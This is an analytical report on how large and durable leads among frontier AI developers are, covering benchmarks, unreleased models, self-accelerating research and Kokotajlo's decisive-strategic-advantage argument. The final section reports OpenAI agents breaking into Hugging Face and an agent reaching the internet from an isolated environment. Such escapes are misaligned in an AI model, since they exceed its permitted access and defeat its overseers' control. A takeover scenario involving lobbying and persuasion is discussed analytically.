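Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, 652 of which were still unsolved in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark made of 68 unsolved problems that Bloom picked as both important and difficult. For each problem, a model has $300 and 72 hours to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

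Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 and two older OpenAI models solved none.

Astra was almost certainly better than Fable 5.1 on the two problems that Astra solved. When Epoch ran Astra repeatedly, it solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four, never spending more than $271. Fable 5.1 tried each once and failed, and a model that solved each problem nine times in ten would fail both only 1% of the time. But two problems are weak evidence about the rest of mathematics, and the overall difference of two solved against none seems too small to mean much. If Fable 5.1 had the same 3% chance on each problem, it would have failed all 68 about 13% of the time.

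Epoch also gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts than the benchmark's rules allow. Astra solved three more problems, for a total of five, at a cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Rivals did not get the same budgets and attempts, so these extra solutions don't widen the measured gap.

By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs that month. The count includes solutions from anyone, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic or Google has caught up with Astra.

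Judging whether a rival has caught up will also become harder. Once a solution is public, a later model may have learned it during training and be copying it rather than discovering it. Epoch can leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends, but the 51 still unsolved are probably the hardest, so a rival that has caught up with Astra may still score zero on them.

### Open models and Chinese models

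Since January 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

At 14 or 15 points a year, 8 points would be more than six months of progress. The two figures can differ because the frontier moves in steps. Suppose the best closed model jumps from 150 to 155 in one release, and an open model reaches 151 four months later. The open model is four months behind the release that passed its level, but it is also four points below that release, and four points is more than three months of progress at the same rate. The real gap may also be larger than the index shows, since Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks.

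Epoch AI reports that every model to top its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads*, a short news item from Tech Jacks Solutions, reports a conflicting finding from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, that American and Chinese models have traded first place several times.

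The two findings could both be right if Stanford used a different ranking, but the news item is a poor source. It also puts a Chinese model, Qwen3.5-Omni, within three points of GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch's index, although the best Qwen 3.5 model in Epoch's published scores is 11 points behind.

### Models that companies have not released

An index can rank only the models that outsiders can test. A company may finish a model months before releasing it, so the order of releases can differ from the order in which companies reached a given capability. If company A keeps its model private for *h*<sub>A</sub> months and company B keeps its own for *h*<sub>B</sub>, then

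A's true lead = A's public lead + *h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub>.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI published ten mathematical results from Astra at the start of August, so OpenAI had the model for at least a month before its release. If OpenAI held Astra back for one month and Anthropic held Fable 5.1 back for three, Astra's public lead of 1.6 months would become a deficit of about two weeks. If the holding times were reversed, the lead would be 3.6 months. Neither company publishes the dates needed to calculate the actual lead.

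The proofs that OpenAI released in October came from an unreleased model. They suggest that OpenAI had something stronger than the public version of Astra, but several other things could explain them. OpenAI chose the problems and decided how much to spend on each, and Epoch's experience with Astra shows that repeated, expensive attempts can more than double the number of solutions.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged after the August results that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not say how many. That number matters because ten solutions from 12 attempts would suggest a much stronger model than ten from 500.

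Models that were already public soon reproduced at least one of the ten August results. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had both proved the existence of nonsofic groups, a long-standing question in algebra. He thought the main obstacle for some results had been asking the right question. For the nonsofic groups result, OpenAI's advantage may have been its choice of problem as much as its model. But anyone attempting the proof in August already knew that one existed, which makes a proof considerably easier to find.

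Secrecy could also make a rival look closer than it is. If one company keeps its best model for internal use while the others release theirs, the public index will keep showing a close race even if that company is far ahead.

### Tests that have become too easy

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model works out unfamiliar interactive games. These scores are so close to 100% that even a much better model could improve on them only slightly.

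The ECI formula shows that a gap between two models can nearly disappear on an easy benchmark. Models with ECI scores of 166 and 170 are about three months of progress apart. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, their expected scores are 98.7% and 99.4%, a difference that a single badly worded question could reverse. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 168, their expected scores would be 40% and 60%.

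Epoch deals with this by adding harder benchmarks. In the summer of 2026 it began tracking 22 more within about a month, at least seven of which feed into the index. The gaps between the top models' scores therefore depend increasingly on a few new tests and on how soon Epoch runs each model on them.

Harder tests don't always separate the leaders either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index in November. Because every model missed that standard, it can't be used to rank them.

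## Could a general-purpose lead grow large despite heavy competition?

No company has held a long lead in general-purpose AI since OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead of its rivals for 50 weeks. Leads are now around three months, and whether they stay that short depends partly on why DeepMind's leads in Go and protein structure were so large. The three explanations for DeepMind's leads support different forecasts, and the reasoning behind each forecast has a weak step.

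If DeepMind won easily because few others were trying, leads in general-purpose AI should stay short as long as many rivals are competing. Some of the world's richest companies are spending heavily on general-purpose AI, but the money may all go to three or four firms.

If selection explains the famous leads, AlphaGo and AlphaFold are a biased sample, and we can learn little from them about general-purpose AI. That isn't evidence for short leads, because ignoring the famous cases only returns people to what they believed before, which was short leads for Hanson and long ones for Yudkowsky. Selection matters less within the general-purpose race, because the main laboratories have all entered the same contest and Epoch scores their ordinary models as well as their record-breaking ones.

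If DeepMind won because it was much more capable than its competitors, another exceptional team might pull far ahead in general-purpose AI. This assumes that skill at one narrow problem carries over to a broad one, and DeepMind's record is mixed evidence. It now builds Google's Gemini models, which in 2025 led Epoch's index for only two weeks in spring and three weeks in late autumn. However, the people who built AlphaFold may not be the ones building Gemini.

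On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson gave a more general reason to expect close rivals. A single secret idea can greatly improve one firm's washing machine, but a nation's output depends on thousands of firms, so no single idea changes it much. He thinks software that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy would be as broad as a nation, so many teams would have to build it, sharing tools and ideas, and none would be far ahead. A Go program is as narrow as an ordinary product, so a jump in Go performance is weak evidence against his view.

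Large language models don't fit Hanson's argument well. One company trains one network on a huge collection of text, and that network can write code, translate and answer legal questions. Its breadth comes from the data, so it doesn't need thousands of firms to build the parts. Even so, Hanson's prediction has held up so far, perhaps because the companies training these networks draw on much the same published research.

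### Heavy spending can support very few rivals

In the entry model from earlier in the report, the number of teams depends on the size of the prize relative to the costs. A prize of $40 million supported two teams when entry cost $10 million and running costs were $2 million a year. If we multiply all three figures by a thousand, the prize is $40 billion and the model still gives two teams. They would expect to spend $40 billion between them, and the winner would still lead by ten years on average. We therefore can't use total spending to predict how long leads will be.

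The number of serious rivals in general-purpose AI depends on how one defines "serious". Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had topped Epoch's index by June 2026, but xAI and several Chinese laboratories were also competing.

With so few companies competing, losing even one could lengthen the lead. Suppose three equally strong rivals together match the leader four times a year, as a three-month average lead implies. If one gave up, the average lead would grow to four and a half months. If two gave up, it would grow to nine months. General Motors left the driverless taxi business after spending $10 billion, so a large investment doesn't guarantee that a company will stay.

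A lead could also grow through the income it brings in. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI raises economic output, which then pays for more chips and data. If most of that income went to the leader, it could buy more computing power than anyone else and extend its lead.

Recent revenue figures don't show the leader pulling further ahead. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times. Anthropic grew partly by taking customers from OpenAI, which had more revenue. So far, income from customers has helped a smaller company catch up, but it might widen the leader's advantage once one company has most of the market.

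### Secrecy, and how methods leak

Facebook, Tencent and David Wu all started from DeepMind's paper when they rebuilt AlphaGo Zero, and Baker's group had an outline of AlphaFold 2 to work from. A company at the general-purpose frontier has little reason to give its rivals that kind of help.

Anthropic guards its methods carefully, as its handling of an outside review shows. From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

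Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this decision in a post, writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This suggests that Anthropic thinks its rivals lack at least some of what it knows. But the company also had other reasons for secrecy, since McCandlish called the information commercially sensitive and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

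Methods can still leak in several ways:

- **Staff moves.** Researchers who change employers take what they remember with them. If a few people are responsible for much of a company's progress, losing one of them could cost it a large part of its lead.
- **Training on a rival's outputs.** A developer can collect a stronger model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, which is known as distillation. This copies abilities that show up in the answers, but doesn't reveal how the rival trained its model. It also requires access, so nobody outside can distil a model that a company keeps to itself.
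- **Published work.** Universities and some companies still publish methods that everyone can use. Developers of open-weight models also let others inspect and modify the finished network.

The more often rivals catch up by copying, the more secrecy lengthens leads. If copying accounts for half of the four matches a year, perfect secrecy would double the average lead from three months to six. If it accounts for three quarters, the average lead would become a year.

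Nobody has measured how much copying helps rivals keep up, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the simulated network attack within a month, which is too soon for copying to explain much of the result. Rivals that build on the same earlier research and have similar computing power can stay close without learning each other's secrets. But if the companies stop publishing, that shared research will matter less over time.

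### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could end up dominating the rest even if AI progress is gradual. He was addressing a common objection to the idea of a runaway leader, which is that under gradual progress many projects will grow together, trade with and steal from each other, and form coalitions against whichever one gets ahead. Kokotajlo calls this gradual path a "soft takeoff" and pictures it as something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

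He later restated the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years has plausibly been enough for one power to dominate the others.
2. When progress speeds up, the lead needed for this shrinks in proportion. At 10 to 100 times the speed, it would be between 0.3 and 3 years.
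3. Leads of that length are fairly common, and one could well exist in AI research.
4. The leader could keep its lead for the few years required by hiding its ideas, because spies and rivals would have much less time to steal them than they had during the Industrial Revolution.

Kokotajlo then withdrew the fourth step because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If every project hides all its ideas and ideas help produce more ideas, the leader's advantage in ideas keeps growing, but the follower still reaches each level after the same delay. He compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

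In practice, projects also use public ideas. Kokotajlo considers a leader that gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources. As public progress speeds up, followers need less and less time to collect as many ideas as the leader has now, so the lead in time shrinks even while the leader adds to its secret ideas.

Suppose the world now finds 100 ideas a year, so a 30-year lead means having 3,000 ideas that nobody else has. A laboratory starts three months ahead, with 25 secret ideas. Progress then speeds up, and the laboratory keeps everything it finds secret, while all other ideas are public. The table shows how long the laboratory takes to reach a lead of 3,000 ideas.

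| Speed of progress | Laboratory finds 10% of new ideas | Laboratory finds 30% of new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | about 30 years | about 10 years |
| 100 times today's | about 3 years | about 1 year |

The laboratory's share of all new ideas and the speed of the whole field matter much more than its starting lead. Beginning three years ahead would save it only about a month in the fastest case. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. In this calculation, his guess holds if the field moves at 100 times today's speed, but not at 10 times.

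The calculation leaves out two opposing effects. A laboratory's secret ideas should speed up its own research and so help it build a lead sooner. But its rivals would hide ideas too, and if three equal laboratories each hid everything they found, none would gain time on the others.

### Replies from both sides

A reader of Kokotajlo's review asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. If so, Kokotajlo's correction weakens the original argument less, because the lead in ideas can grow while the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo answered "maybe", and thought a better model might tie dominance to ideas. Another reader pointed out that spying and leaks depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as the technology. A company could then keep more of its ideas secret than in earlier periods of fast growth. Kokotajlo agreed that this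 would matter, but wasn't sure it would matter enough.

Christiano agrees that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he doesn't think a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight the American government, because it might gain control of the government by using advanced AI for lobbying and persuasion. That would require a lead over the government in a few specific skills, and perhaps only a short lead over other AI companies.

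AI Impacts is more sceptical of sudden dominance. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the main arguments for expecting a large jump when AI reaches human level and finds none convincing. The researchers say that a decisive advantage arguably requires such a jump, an assumption Kokotajlo rejects. They would see AlphaZero's ability to play several games as a more serious warning if people had put real effort into that skill beforehand. They would also be more worried if quantitative models showed AI speeding up its own development very quickly.

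### What three months is worth at different speeds

If capability doubles every *d* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead has a capability gap of

2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>.

For a lead of three months, this gives:

| Capability doubles every | Capability gap | Task length if the rival's model manages 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 34 hours |
| 2 months | 2.8-fold | 57 hours |
| 1 month | 8-fold | 160 hours |

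The last column measures capability by the length of task a model can complete. The top row is close to the recent pace of public models, judging by Epoch's index.

A three-month lead matters much more when progress is four times as fast. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, the leader's model can do 34-hour tasks when its rival's can do 20-hour tasks. That makes it a better product, but few people would call it a decisive advantage. If the length doubles every month, the leader can give its model a month's work while its rival can give its own only half a week's. Even that might not amount to dominance, because success in business or war also depends on money, factories and allies.

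### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The most likely source of such a speed-up is AI that does AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised it, so the figure doesn't show how much research AI does alone.

Other figures from the company are more dramatic but hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that the typical Anthropic engineer now adds eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

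METR's assessment is the best outside evidence of how fast Anthropic is progressing. thezvi quotes its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement). METR thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though its researchers wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

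This was a larger effect than Anthropic had reported. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September, found no sustained doubling of pace, and thezvi gives its estimate as at least 1.5 times. Part of the difference comes from models Anthropic hasn't released. From the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. An acceleration is easier to see when the internal models are included.

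METR's estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic may therefore have sped up more than the field as a whole, which could be the start of a lead. But OpenAI held first place for most of the earlier period, so Anthropic may only have been catching up.

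METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, doesn't explain the change.

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal polls, people using the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is hard to reconcile with the company being only twice as fast. The staff may be overestimating their gains, or they may write code much faster but still have to wait for experiments to finish. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already doubted a claimed fourfold gain.

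### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A doubling of pace is not the same as a runaway process. Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Their model has two feedback loops:

- Better algorithms can make further improvements easier or harder to find.
- Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements.

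They add the strengths of the two loops together. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates by itself, and if it is below 1, progress gradually slows. Suppose the total is 0.7. Each time algorithms become twice as efficient, the yearly amount of new improvement rises by a factor of 2<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 1.6. It would have to double to keep the growth rate steady, so the growth rate falls by about a fifth. If the total is 1.3, the yearly amount rises about 2.5 times and the growth rate goes up by about a quarter.

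The economists roughly estimated that each extra point on the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, they put the gain per point at about 9% since coding agents appeared. They concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" but was getting stronger.

The gains compound, so at 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point makes research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, and a 15% gain per point makes it about 7 times as productive. If engineers exaggerate how much AI helps them, the true figure is below 9%. But the estimate predates METR's report, and staff say the newest internal model gives them about twice the gain they reported a few months earlier.

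Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, said in a July note for METR (2026) that shortages of data, chips or experiments might make an acceleration fade. They didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In the autumn, METR found no clear sign of a shortage that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds several times as more data came in.

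Outsiders may also find it hard to tell when the process has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its model, an AI developer can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and can also make rapid progress without crossing it. METR's doubling could therefore occur on either side of the threshold.

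In late November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) listed a TechCrunch headline reporting Anthropic's warning that it was very close to AI that builds itself. If the company is right, estimates from September and October are already out of date.

### Would one company get the speed-up first?

Faster research widens a time lead only if rivals get the same speed-up much later. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and its research becomes *s* times as fast. After *D* months, its rival's research speeds up by the same factor. The leader's time lead afterwards is

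(3 + *D*(*s* − 1)) / *s* months.

| Speed-up | Rival gets it after | Time lead afterwards | Margin, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 3 months | 6 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 7.5 months | 15 |
| 10 times | 3 months | 3 months | 30 |
| 10 times | 12 months | 11 months | 111 |

If the rival gets the speed-up three months late, the time lead doesn't change. If the delay is longer and the speed-up is large, the time lead grows until it roughly equals the delay. But the margin grows with the speed-up even when the rival is only three months late. People who expect rivals to stay close in time and people who expect a huge gap in capability could therefore both be right.

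The main American companies seem to be speeding up at around the same time. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes all of them as having begun to automate much of their research and engineering. The personal blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". It also reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "High" rating for its ability to improve AI.

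These are the companies' own descriptions, and METR's study covered only Anthropic, so outsiders can't compare the size of the gains. Unreleased models make the comparison harder. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, and METR's results suggest that they included its best research tools. A rival might get an equally good research model a few weeks or a year later, and the public rankings wouldn't show which.

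What limits research affects both how fast it progresses and who benefits. If the main limit is the chips available for experiments, the company with the most chips should gain most from automated researchers, and a rival with equally good algorithms but fewer chips would fall behind. If the limit is a few people's judgement about which experiments to run, a rival could hire some of those people.

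### What the pauses do to a lead

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed or paused some of their AI training in 2026. Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* reports that OpenAI delayed related training runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI paused the trial-and-error training of its most advanced models after an agent reached the internet from an environment that the company had meant to isolate. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training of this kind for several weeks.

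If the leader stops all progress while its rivals continue, its time lead shrinks by a week for each week it pauses. Anthropic's lead on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-November was about six weeks of progress, so a six-week stop could have erased it. A pause also reduces relative capability more when the field is moving faster. A company that falls two weeks behind loses about 8% in relative capability if capability doubles every four months, and more than a quarter if it doubles every month.

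The real pauses probably set developers back less than this, because they stopped only some kinds of training. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points higher on the index than the model it had launched in September.

Holding back a release can help a leader, because the company can still use the model for its own research while rivals can't test it or train on its answers. A pause in training or running the model has the opposite effect. OpenAI said its September pause also covered running its most capable models with tools, which would have stopped those models from helping with most research.

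Anthropic argues that a halt by one company would only change who leads. It says it would slow down or stop only if other laboratories near the frontier did the same and could prove it. This makes sense if leads last three months, because a company that stopped alone for longer than that would expect to be overtaken. A company with a two-year lead could stop for a year without being overtaken, so the close race makes voluntary pauses harder.

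In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If every company stopped for the same three months, the leader would still be as many months ahead afterward, unless followers had used the break to buy chips, hire the leader's staff or study its released models.

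A company that broke an agreement to slow down would gain a much larger lead. If three laboratories halved their pace for a year while a fourth continued at full speed, the fourth would gain six months of progress on the others, about twice the usual lead at the frontier.
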